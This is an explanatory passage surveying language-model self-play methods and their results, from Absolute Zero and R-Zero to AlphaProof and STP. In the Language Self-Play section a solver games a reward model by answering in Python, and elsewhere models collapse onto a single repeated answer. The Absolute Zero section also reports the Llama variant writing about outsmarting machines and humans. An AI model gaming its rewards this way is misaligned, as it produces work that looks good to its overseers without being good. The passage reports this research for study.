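The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format and −1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer also gets −1 if it fails to produce a valid problem. The training software uses both sets of rewards to update the same network. It first compares each reward with the average for the same role and type of problem, so a correct answer counts for more on a type of problem the model usually gets wrong.

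### Results from Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues trained several open models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, and tested them on three coding benchmarks and six math benchmarks. The overall score is the average of the coding average and the math average. In the table, 7B means a model has about seven billion weights, and the Coder models had extra training on code before the experiment.

| Starting model | Overall score before | After | Gain in coding | Gain in math |
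|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 3.2 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 3.6 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Every model improved, and the larger Coder models gained more. Most of the improvement was in math, although the models had practised only on code.

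The paper's main claim is that the Coder-7B version of Absolute Zero outscored every comparable model trained on human-collected problems, with 50.4 against 48.6 for the next best. This 1.8-point lead is small, since two of the math benchmarks have only 30 questions each, and one more correct answer on either would raise the overall score by about 0.3 points. The runner-up started from a different model, the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, and trained on 57,000 problems. Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from that starting point. Among systems that started from Coder-7B, the best one trained on human problems scored 44.3, well behind Absolute Zero.

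Most of the rival systems had trained on either code or math, so averaging the two subjects puts them at a disadvantage. In math, the best rival scored 45.8 and Absolute Zero's Coder-7B scored 39.1. In coding, the best rival scored 61.3 and Coder-7B scored 61.6. These results suggest that problems written by a model can be about as useful as a modest collection of human-written ones, but not that they are better.

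Zhao and colleagues also tested the ordinary 7B model with parts of the system removed. The full system raised the model's overall score from 39.8 to 46.8. With deduction problems alone, the score reached only 43.3. It reached 43.8 without induction problems, and also 43.8 when the proposer no longer saw earlier problems. When they trained only the solver, so that the proposer could improve only through what it picked up from that training, the score was still 45.4. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore did not depend on rewarding the proposer. The model could already write useful problems when asked, and the executor could check them.

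The Llama version occasionally wrote alarming passages while working on problems, including one about outsmarting intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. Zhao and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they concluded that systems of this kind still need human oversight.

### R-Zero and the majority vote

A Python executor can check only what someone can express as a program. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the executor with a vote among the solver's own answers.

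 Huang and colleagues start with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes math questions and a Solver that answers them, and train the copies separately. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the official one. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Before that penalty, a question on which five of the ten answers agree earns 1, and one on which nine agree earns 0.2. Absolute Zero's formula would give 0.5 and 0.1 for problems solved at those rates, and it would pay more for harder ones.

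The target is one half because of how the Solver learns. Training compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above their average. If all the answers get the same reward, none is above average and the Solver learns nothing. A reward that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$, which is the learnability score from the robot experiments and is largest when $p$ is one half.

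However, $\hat{p}$ measures agreement, not correctness. An ambiguous question may split the answers evenly and earn the Challenger the maximum reward. If six of the ten answers share the same mistake, the Solver then trains on that mistake. Huang and colleagues chose math partly because its answers are definite enough to compare. They also filter the 8,000 questions that the trained Challenger writes in each round, so the Solver trains only on those where three to seven of its ten answers agree. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026), which describes a later self-play system that uses a program as its verifier, notes that people set these limits by hand and that every candidate question uses up solver attempts. At ten answers per question, R-Zero needs 80,000 answers per round just to select its questions.

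R-Zero still improved its models for a few rounds before performance fell, even though the official answers became less accurate each round. According to the paper's tables, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.6 to 49.9 on math and from 26.3 to 31.2 on general reasoning. (The abstract gives different gains, of 6.49 and 7.54 points.) Absolute Zero reached 46.4 and 29.3 on the same tests. R-Zero scored higher in math with all four starting models, but it had practised on math questions, while Absolute Zero had practised on code. In general reasoning, the two scored nearly the same with one model, and Absolute Zero led by 16.0 to 11.1 with another.

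Without filtering, the 4B model's general reasoning score was 26.7, barely above where it started. Training the Challenger also helped. Questions from an untrained Challenger produced about a third of the math improvement in the 4B model and about two-thirds in the 8B model.

Huang and colleagues also tried using one network for both roles, as Absolute Zero does. Its math score peaked at 47.3 after the first round, while the version with two networks reached 49.1 after the third. They suspect that a model answering its own questions is overconfident. Absolute Zero probably has less of this problem because the executor, rather than the model, determines the right answer. *Agent0* also trains two agents from one starting model against each other, and lets them use tools.

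### Games and instructions

The rules of a game can also serve as the verifier. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a language model play both sides of three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with a three-card deck. At each turn the model writes out its reasoning and then its move, and it receives a reward only when the game ends.

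One side in a game may have a built-in advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. SPIRAL therefore compares each result with the running average for that game and side. Without this adjustment, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps.

Playing the three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight math and reasoning benchmarks from 34.0 to 44.5. A version trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7. Playing only Kuhn poker, a three-card game, raised the score to 43.4. The researchers think the model learned habits that also help in math, such as working through cases and calculating expected values. But Kuhn poker contains very little mathematics, so self-play probably also helped the model use knowledge it already had. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions, gained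 only 2 points.

Ordinary requests, such as explaining a difference between two kinds of school, have neither a winner nor a single right answer. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, used a reward model for these requests, a network that scores how good a response is. One model again plays both challenger and solver. At first the game is zero-sum. The solver tries to get high scores, and the challenger earns more when the scores are low.

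A challenger with this objective can score well by making impossible requests, much like the maze builder that walls off the goal. After 1,000 rounds of training, one of its requests was for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 meters using a single scuba tank. The solver also learned to exploit one reward model by answering most requests in Python code, whether or not code was useful. Kuba and colleagues reduced these problems by having the original model also rate each exchange on a seven-point scale for clarity and helpfulness, and adding the rating to both players' rewards. The game was no longer zero-sum, since both players were rewarded for a sensible question with a good answer.

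GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers against those of the original, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Because ties are possible, the original would win only about a third of comparisons with itself. The self-play model won 40.6%, the purely zero-sum version 40.1%, and a model trained on an existing set of instructions 40.9%. Self-play did about as well as training on the instructions, but both methods relied on the same outside reward model, so self-play was "data-free" only in the sense that it needed no existing instructions. *J-Zero* (2026) also trains a judge, along with the challenger and solver.

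### Breaking and repairing real software

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that systems such as Absolute Zero cannot acquire knowledge beyond the fixed rules of their environment and what the model already knows. Someone who practised only with a Python interpreter, they say, could learn every detail of the language but not the much larger body of knowledge in real software projects. Their collaboration, led by Meta researchers, therefore built a system that starts from such projects.

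The system receives each project as a Docker image, a package containing the code and everything needed to run it. One model breaks the code and later repairs it. To break it, the model explores the project, works out how to run the tests, introduces a bug and weakens the tests that would have revealed it. The model then has to make the broken code meet the test requirements that were removed. It sees those requirements and the broken project, but no description of the bug in English.

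Automatic checks then decide whether the bug is usable. A minimum number of tests must pass on the original code and fail on the broken code, and the weakened tests must hide at least some of those failures. Every changed file must also contribute to the bug, so restoring any one file must make at least one failing test pass. To prevent cheating, the software deletes the project's history before the repair begins and restores the original test files before scoring the repair.

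The bug-writer's reward resembles Absolute Zero's but includes penalties. With $s$ as the share of successful repair attempts, it is

$$r_{\text{inject}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A bug repaired in one of eight attempts earns 0.775, one repaired in half of them earns 0.1, and one repaired in seven of eight loses 0.575. Even with this reward, when the researchers simply asked for bugs, the model settled on trivial one-line changes that taught the solver little. They got better results by telling it to remove large pieces of code or undo changes recorded in the project's history. The system also turns failed repairs into new bugs, which gives the solver practice on mistakes like its own.

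Self-play raised the starting model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of problems from real software projects. For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same projects with human-written problem descriptions and the matching tests. The self-play model scored higher throughout training, even though the benchmarks describe their problems in English and the self-play problems had no English descriptions.

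This is stronger evidence than the average score in Absolute Zero, because the two versions shared a starting model, settings and projects. But it does not show that self-play can replace human work on software. The system accepts only test files that were already in the project, so people had effectively written much of the standard for a correct repair, as well as the code and the history that suggested realistic bugs. That standard is also incomplete, since *SWE-growth* (2026), which adds a teacher to self-play on injected bugs, cautions that a repair can pass its tests and still be incorrect or insecure.

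### Explorer-Zero

Much everyday software has no tests for checking whether a model has done something useful. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) generates both the task and the check by having the proposer do the task first, as Alice did for Bob. Its most demanding setting is AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for things like payments, shared expenses and to-do lists.

The proposer first explores the apps and announces a possible task, such as finding a restaurant bill, recording each person's share and requesting the money. It then carries out the steps, saving the state of the apps after each part and at the end, and writes the final task description. The software resets the apps and gives the solver the description but not the saved states. If the apps finish in the saved final state, the solver scores 1. Otherwise it scores the fraction of the intermediate states it reached,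 so completing two parts out of three scores 0.67.

This partial credit helps with tasks that the solver almost always fails. If it succeeds 5% of the time and makes eight attempts, there is a 66% chance that all eight will fail. If only complete success earned a reward, those attempts would all score zero and the solver would learn nothing from them. With partial credit, it can learn from a failed attempt that got further than the others.

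The proposer's reward is highest for tasks solved half the time, as in R-Zero, with bonuses for tasks that have several distinct parts and use a variety of actions. The table shows success rates in AppWorld and two text-based environments, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments). The AppWorld figures are for a 30B model and the others are for a 4B model. Self-Challenging is an earlier method in which a fixed proposer writes tasks and programs to check them.

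| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| R-Zero | 24.3% | 24.8% | 47.3% |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

In AppWorld, Explorer-Zero came within 3 points of training on human-written tasks, a gap about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations. In the other two environments, training on human-written tasks was clearly better. Combining Explorer-Zero with human-written tasks gave the best results in all three environments, but the combined version also trained for 200 extra steps, which may explain some of its advantage.

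Success rates were much higher when the proposer acted in the environment before writing the task. In AppWorld, the success rate was 29.5% when the proposer wrote tasks from a description of the environment, and 45.8% when it carried out the task first. Adding the intermediate parts raised the rate to 59.7%, but this changed both the tasks and the solver's rewards, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of partial credit.

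Having the proposer do the task before describing it proves that the final state is reachable, but not that the description matches it. If the proposer left one person out and then wrote "ask everyone for their share", a solver that followed the instruction correctly would fail the check. Explorer-Zero rejects tasks that mention apps the proposer never used, but that rule would not catch this mistake.

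### What comes from outside

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes SPICE, which turns passages from a large collection of documents into questions whose answers are in the documents. The paper's own method, R-Few, adds a small number of human-written examples to R-Zero.

The table lists what each system receives from outside its training loop. A dash means the system does not need that input during self-play.

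| System | Pretrained model | Verifier | Text corpus | Code repositories | Resettable software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Yes | Python | – | – | Python interpreter |
| R-Zero | Yes | None (the solver's answers vote) | – | – | – |
| SPICE | Yes | Answers found in documents | Yes | – | – |
| SPIRAL | Yes | Game rules | – | – | Game engine |
| Language Self-Play | Yes | Reward model, plus the original model's ratings | – | – | – |
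| Self-play SWE-RL | Yes | Project tests | – | Yes | Docker images |
| Explorer-Zero | Yes | Comparison with saved states | – | – | Simulated apps and text worlds |

R-Zero needs the least, but it is the only one in the table with no outside check on its answers. The others get their checks from software, documents or another model, which helps explain why researchers have concentrated on certain subjects. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed studies of language-model self-play and found most of them in areas such as math and coding, where a program can verify the result.

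Every system in the table starts from a model pretrained on a very large body of mostly human text. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, but a language model with random weights could not write a valid Python program or a readable question. Pretraining also influences which questions a model writes. Yu and colleagues had several models write requests without any examples, and the mixtures differed markedly between models. The most varied set scored 12.0 on a measure of how many distinct kinds of request it contained. Prompting with an existing set of instructions as examples raised the score to 29.1.

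## What limits language-model self-play, and what does it still take from humans?

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, but language-model self-play starts from a pretrained model, and this difference is hard to avoid. Two random Go players still finish their games, and every game has a winner, so a program can learn from random moves. A language model choosing at random from a vocabulary of, say, 50,000 words and word fragments would write a particular program ten fragments long about once in $10^{47}$ attempts. Until the model wrote something valid, every attempt would earn the same reward and it would learn nothing.

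Pretraining supplies the model's language, its ability to program and much of its knowledge of how people solve problems. Self-play then raises test scores, but a higher score may mean either that the model has learned a new skill or that it uses an old one more reliably.

### New skills or existing ones

Some results, such as SPIRAL's improvement in math from playing poker, suggest that much of the gain from self-play comes from skills the model already had. Huang and colleagues also trained R-Zero's 4B model on a set of human-labeled math problems. Its average math score rose from 42.6 to 50.6, compared with 49.9 when it trained on its own questions and answers. Such different training material led to nearly the same score, so the model probably had most of the ability already.

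Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this idea by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a base model (one that has had only pretraining) solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 60% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 6% to 30%, but with 256 attempts the base model would almost certainly solve both problems and the trained model only A.

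Yue and colleagues found that in math, coding and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one math benchmark, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and 24 of the problems had at least one sound solution. But a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model beat its base model however many attempts each had, so a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger one.

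These experiments used problems people had collected rather than self-play, although self-play systems update their models in much the same way. They also covered only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) describe the debate more conditionally in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, saying that reinforcement learning may mostly sharpen existing behavior unless something broadens the model's exploration. They also note that Qwen models, which most of these experiments used, improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

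Greater reliability can still have large effects on long tasks. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete a 20-step task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will complete the task about 36% of the time, even though it has learned no new kind of step. Yue and colleagues' benchmarks would show little of this effect, because their problems were short enough for the base models to solve occasionally.

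### Answer keys that get worse

R-Zero marks its own work by majority vote, and its answer key became less accurate as its questions became harder. The Solver from the first round of training got 59% of the first round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's. Huang and colleagues used Gemini to check the official answers over four rounds:

| Round | Official answers judged correct | 4B model's math score |
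|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 |

An earlier check of the first three rounds, with GPT-4o as the judge, gave higher figures (79%, 69% and 63%) but a similar decline.

Huang and colleagues concluded that wrong answers were not the main cause of the drop in the fourth round. The 4B model was still improving when about half of its answer key was wrong, while a 0.6B model began to decline after the first round, when 70.6% of its answer key was correct. The researchers suspect that training a model only on its own output makes it less varied or strengthens its biases.

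### Why wrong answers may do little harm

Wilson and colleagues, who include R-Zero's lead author, studied how a model can learn from an unreliable answer key. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same human-collected math problems, once with the true answers and once with majority votes. Each training step combined the effects of 256 problems into one change to the model's weights.

If $v_i$ is the change that problem $i$ calls for, the size of the total is

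$$\left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i \right\rVert = s\,\sqrt{B\,(1 + (B-1)\,\bar\rho)}$$

where $B$ is the number of problems, $s$ is the typical size of one change, and $\bar\rho$ measures how far the changes point in the same direction. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With true answers, $\bar\rho$ was about 0.02, so 256 problems produce a total about 40 times as large as a single change. Suppose 30% of the answers are wrong and the resulting errors are unrelated. If each error is the size of a typical change, the 77 errors add up to only about 9 times that size, because most of them cancel out. The correct answers reinforce one another and largely determine what the model learns.

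The cancellation depends on the mistakes being unrelated. When the researchers randomly reversed 20% of the correct rewards, the overall direction of the update did not change. They then reversed the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right. The update's similarity to the proper direction fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. With about 30% reversed by this rule, the update pointed slightly away from the proper direction. A misconception that affects many questions could therefore do far more damage than a larger number of isolated mistakes.

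Training with true answers still produced a better model than training with voting, which mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more consistently. After 20 training steps, voting had raised the accuracy of single answers on a standard math test by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from true answers. But when each model answered every question 64 times, the accuracy of its most common answer rose by only 2.6 points with voting, compared with 9.9 with true answers.

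Training on votes did correct some mistakes, however. Of 66 hard problems on which the model's most common answer was initially wrong, 13 had a correct most common answer after training, about three times as many as chance variation would produce. The model had not trained on those problems, so something it learned from others must have carried over. These runs were short, and people had written the problems. A model that writes its own questions may write many that are ambiguous in the same way, and the resulting errors would not cancel out.

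### When voting stops working

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model for longer on majority votes among its own answers. On two sets of math problems, the model improved about as much as it did when trained on true answers. On a larger and harder set, it kept pace at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. It began writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question.

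A model that answers "1" to every question maximizes the reward, because all of its answers agree and the vote measures only agreement. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows formally that, for a single question, continued training on votes drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 100%, whether that answer is right or wrong.

A model can keep its other abilities after such a collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that a model trained on votes scored about the same on coding and general questions before and after collapsing. Its reasoning stayed mostly intact, but it inserted a wrong final answer that it could repeat consistently. Models rewarded for their own confidence, however, got worse at other tasks.

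Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. One is to stop training at the peak, which they located using true answers for 1% of the problems. Another is to take the votes from a fixed copy of the starting model, so that the learner cannot change its own answer key. Fixed votes worked about as well as fresh ones in this experiment, but Wilson and colleagues found that fixed votes provided much less of the useful update.

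The other remedy is to train on easy problems. When the researchers kept only the third of the problems on which the model's answers agreed most, the model improved over three full passes through them without collapsing. R-Zero does nearly the opposite by rewarding questions on which the model's answers split evenly. Those questions are useful for learning if the answer key is right, but a majority vote is least reliable on them. A system without an outside check therefore has to choose between questions hard enough to learn from and reliable answers.

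### Repetitive questions

A proposer can also earn rewards by repeating a kind of question that was rewarded before. Removing R-Zero's penalty for similar questions cut the 4B model's improvement by about half in both math and general reasoning. The penalty compares word sequences within one batch, so it cannot detect a question repeated from an earlier round or the same problem in different words.

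Yu and colleagues argue that proposers tend to favor neat, familiar tasks like those in their pretraining data and neglect rare but demanding ones. Older questions also lose value as the solver improves, so a growing collection of them may offer less and less useful practice. One remedy is to add human examples, as R-Few does. According to *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, R-Few trains its solver on medium-difficulty questions from both people and the model.

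### Where new information comes from

In a loop like R-Zero's, all the training data comes from the model's weights and from chance. The model may become more consistent or combine things it knows in useful ways, but it cannot learn the result of an experiment that its original training data never mentioned.

A verifier brings in information from outside the model, but often very little. A verdict of "right" or "wrong" carries at most one bit, and only when both are equally likely. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, the average verdict carries about 0.29 bits. An environment can provide much more, such as an error message, the contents of an app or the output of a program. Zhao and colleagues chose code for Absolute Zero partly because a programming language can express any computation, so a Python interpreter will never run out of new results. But those results only show what programs do,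 not which programs people need or whether a drug works.

Search can improve a model without adding facts about the world, by using computation to work out the consequences of what is already known. AlphaGo Zero's search used the rules of Go to improve on its network's first guess. A majority vote is a much simpler way to use extra computation, since the most common of many answers is usually better than a single one. However, voting helps only while the answers differ. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of the most common answer over a single one shrank by about 21 points in 20 steps, so training used up much of the advantage it depended on. AlphaGo Zero's search, by contrast, still added more than 2,000 Elo points after 40 days of training.

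Training can raise the limit set by the vote. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training on votes raised the accuracy of a model's most common answer from 66.4% to 85.2%. Even so, Chen and colleagues' survey of self-improvement finds that systems with stronger checks have improved more. The survey ranks formal verifiers as the strongest check and a model's own judgment as the weakest.

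### Questions from documents

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPICE* that self-play without an outside source stalls because the model trains on its own factual errors, which then compound, and because the proposer has no information that the solver lacks. SPICE uses a collection of 20,000 documents as the outside source. One model plays both roles. As proposer, it sees a passage from a document, writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. As solver, it has to answer without seeing the passage. The proposer's reward is highest for questions that the solver gets right half the time.

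For example, one passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. Later, the proposer described an alien world with perfect solar eclipses and asked for the distance to its star. The solver had to calculate this from the sizes of the star and moon and the distance to the moon.

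Liu and colleagues compared SPICE with other methods on 11 math and general reasoning benchmarks. "Stronger proposer" means a fixed 32B model wrote the questions.

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Stronger proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
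| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE scored highest with all four models. In a separate test with the 4B model, it scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them, so about three-fifths of the improvement did not depend on the documents. Math documents alone gave the best math score, and general documents alone gave the best general reasoning score.

The documents do not guarantee correct answers, because the proposer may misread a passage or write a question that the passage does not settle, and nothing outside the model checks for this. Training stopped after 640 steps, so it is unknown whether SPICE would eventually stall. SPICE still needs human writing, since people wrote the documents that supply its new information.

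### Longer runs and tasks without clear answers

Some self-play systems now improve for longer. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images without external data, reported that accuracy was still rising after five rounds, whereas R-Zero's 4B model peaked after three. Five rounds is still a short test compared with AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games. Yu and colleagues, however, report that a 7B math model improved from 45.3 to 50.6 over three rounds of training on its own answers, after which further rounds added little or made it worse. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from successive updates did not cancel completely. Over nine steps, they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, which could become a problem in a long run.

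Researchers have made less progress on tasks without clear answers, which most self-play studies avoid. Yu and colleagues tested how well AI judges could replace a verifier on such tasks, using 150 cases selected because length, formatting or tone might mislead a judge. Nine models preferred the right response in only 36% to 54% of cases on average, and in 64% to 84% when given explicit scoring criteria. The judges would probably do better on ordinary cases, but self-play tends to produce difficult ones, because a model rewarded for pleasing a judge will learn which superficial features the judge prefers. Even with the criteria, the best judge was wrong in about one case in six, and mistakes that consistently favor long or confident answers do not cancel out.

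## What changes when every answer can be checked exactly?

AI judges make consistent mistakes, and a majority vote measures only agreement. Mathematicians can avoid both problems by writing a proof in a formal language, because a computer can then check every step. Formal mathematics has fixed rules and an exact score, like Go, but it has no opponent. Polu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, pointed out that when a statement is too hard for a prover, nothing in the setup supplies an easier one to try first. They argued that the key role of self-play is to provide a curriculum without supervision, which a system that proves theorems has to get some other way.

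### How a proof checker works

Most of the theorem-proving systems in this section use a formal language called Lean. The user writes a statement, which Lean treats as a goal, and then gives commands called *tactics*. Each tactic either settles a goal or replaces it with new goals that should be easier.

In a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, the first tactic uses the assumption to write the numbers as $2m$ and $2n$, so the goal becomes showing that $2m + 2n$ is twice some whole number. The second proposes $m + n$ as that number, and the third does the algebra. When no goals remain, a small program called the kernel checks the whole proof against the rules of logic. Unless the kernel has a bug, it rejects any proof with an unjustified step, however convincing the proof looks. A failed attempt is less informative, since the statement may be false or the prover may have missed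 the proof.

A Go player has at most 362 moves to choose from, but a tactic can contain any formula, such as the $m + n$ above, so nobody can list all the options. Polu and colleagues used a language model to suggest tactics. They trained it by *expert iteration*, in which a model attempts many proofs, trains on those the checker accepts and tries again. After eight rounds, it proved 62.6% of held-out theorems in a single attempt, up from 56.3%.

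### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but not whether the statement means what its author intended. If a translator accidentally assumes that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion follows and the proof is trivial. Lean's conventions can also cause translation errors. For example, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula that is true in a textbook may be false in Lean.

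Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, give some idea of how common bad statements are. They examined 20 statements that their system had failed to prove, taken from LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements translated from ordinary mathematical language. Sixteen were accurate translations, but only seven of the 20 were provable, so at least nine were accurate translations of flawed problems, such as ones that left out an assumption.

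A prover can also change the statement it is trying to prove. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) includes the instructions for a model that edits a Lean file over several rounds. The model is told to keep comparing its working statement with the original and to restore the original wording if they differ. A program can make the same comparison more reliably at the end, but only if somebody has kept a trusted copy of the original statement.

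### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. The full account appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof searches over tactics much as AlphaZero searches over moves, and its network trains on every proof that Lean accepts.

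In Go, the search has to allow for the opponent's replies. A proof has only one player, but a tactic may split a goal into several, all of which need proofs. According to *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a reader's notes on a blog post by AlphaProof's co-author Julian Schrittwieser, the search scores such a split by its hardest goal. That goal has much the same effect as an opponent's best reply in Go. Suppose one tactic leaves two goals, which the network rates at 0.9 and 0.2, and another leaves a single goal rated at 0.5. The first tactic scores only 0.2, so the second ranks higher. An average would favor the first, at 0.55, although the prover will probably fail on its second goal.

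AlphaProof's training problems began as about a million problems written by people, which DeepMind translated into Lean with a fine-tuned Gemini model. Nature Asia (2025), in a press release on the *Nature* paper, puts the number of translated statements at 80 million, which would be about 80 per original problem. An unfaithful translation can still be useful practice, because it is still a definite statement and Lean can check a proof of it. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it can learn from false ones too.

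For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, people translated the six problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. However, the systems took up to three days on some problems, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

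AlphaProof continued to train during the contest. A problem it never solved gave it no successful proofs to learn from, so it generated a curriculum of variations on that problem, trained on its proofs of those and returned to the original. Lean checked every step. Rute (2024), in a Lean forum post, relayed examples of the variations from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, such as proving a statement only for even numbers, for rational numbers or for numbers below some limit.

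Lean can confirm an answer only after a person or a model proposes it. One of the 2024 problems asked for all pairs of whole numbers with a certain property, and the answer is the single pair (1, 1). In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), a forum thread started by a member of the AlphaProof team, a reader quoted the paper's explanation that Gemini 1.5 Pro had suggested hundreds of candidate answers to problems of this kind, and the right answer was among them every time.

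AlphaProof is therefore more like the versions of AlphaGo that began with human games than like AlphaGo Zero. It found its own proofs and wrote its own variations, but it started from a language model and a million human problems, and people had set the contest problems it varied. DeepMind said AlphaProof would not have been possible without the contributors to Lean and its library of formal mathematics, Mathlib. The medal is good evidence that search and exact checking can take a prover well beyond the proofs it has seen, but much weaker evidence that a prover can do without human problems.

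### A prover that writes its own conjectures

Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) adds a second role, the *conjecturer*, which writes new statements for the prover to attempt. They introduced it because expert iteration runs out of correct new proofs to train on. At one stage of training, their model wrote 2.5 million proofs for the statements it had not yet proved. Only 131 were correct, or about one in 19,000, so nearly all of the computation went into attempts the model could not learn from.

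One language model acts as both conjecturer and prover. As conjecturer, it takes a theorem, its proof and one lemma (a smaller result) used in the proof, and writes a related statement. For example, from $1 + x^2 \le (1+x)^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, it produced the harder claim that $(1+x)^{2n} \ge 1 + x^n$ for every whole number $n \ge 1$. As prover, it then tries to prove each conjecture 32 times, and Lean checks each attempt.

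The conjecturer trains on conjectures that the prover solved in at least one attempt and at most eight. Some further rules keep it from drifting:

- The proof has to use the lemma that the conjecturer started from.
- The software discards the fifth of the remaining conjectures whose proofs are shortest relative to the length of the statement, since a long statement with a short proof is often just complicated.
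- It gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements in the human-derived collection, so that the conjecturer does not settle on one topic.

In the main Lean experiment, STP wrote 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs over 48 rounds. It proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, while the best earlier result from expert iteration was 13.2%. Many of the remaining statements were unprovable, so the 28.5% understates how well it did. If the hand-checked sample is representative, about 54% of the collection is provable, and STP had proved roughly half of that. The sample had only 20 statements, so the provable share could be anywhere from 39% to 68%.

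STP also did well on problems outside its training collection. With 3,200 attempts per problem, it proved 65.0% of miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly high-school competition problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, trained from the same starting model with ordinary reinforcement learning, proved 54.9%. STP's training included a separate set of miniF2F problems, but without them it still scored 61.1%. STP proved only 8 of the 644 problems in PutnamBench, which are harder and come from an undergraduate competition.

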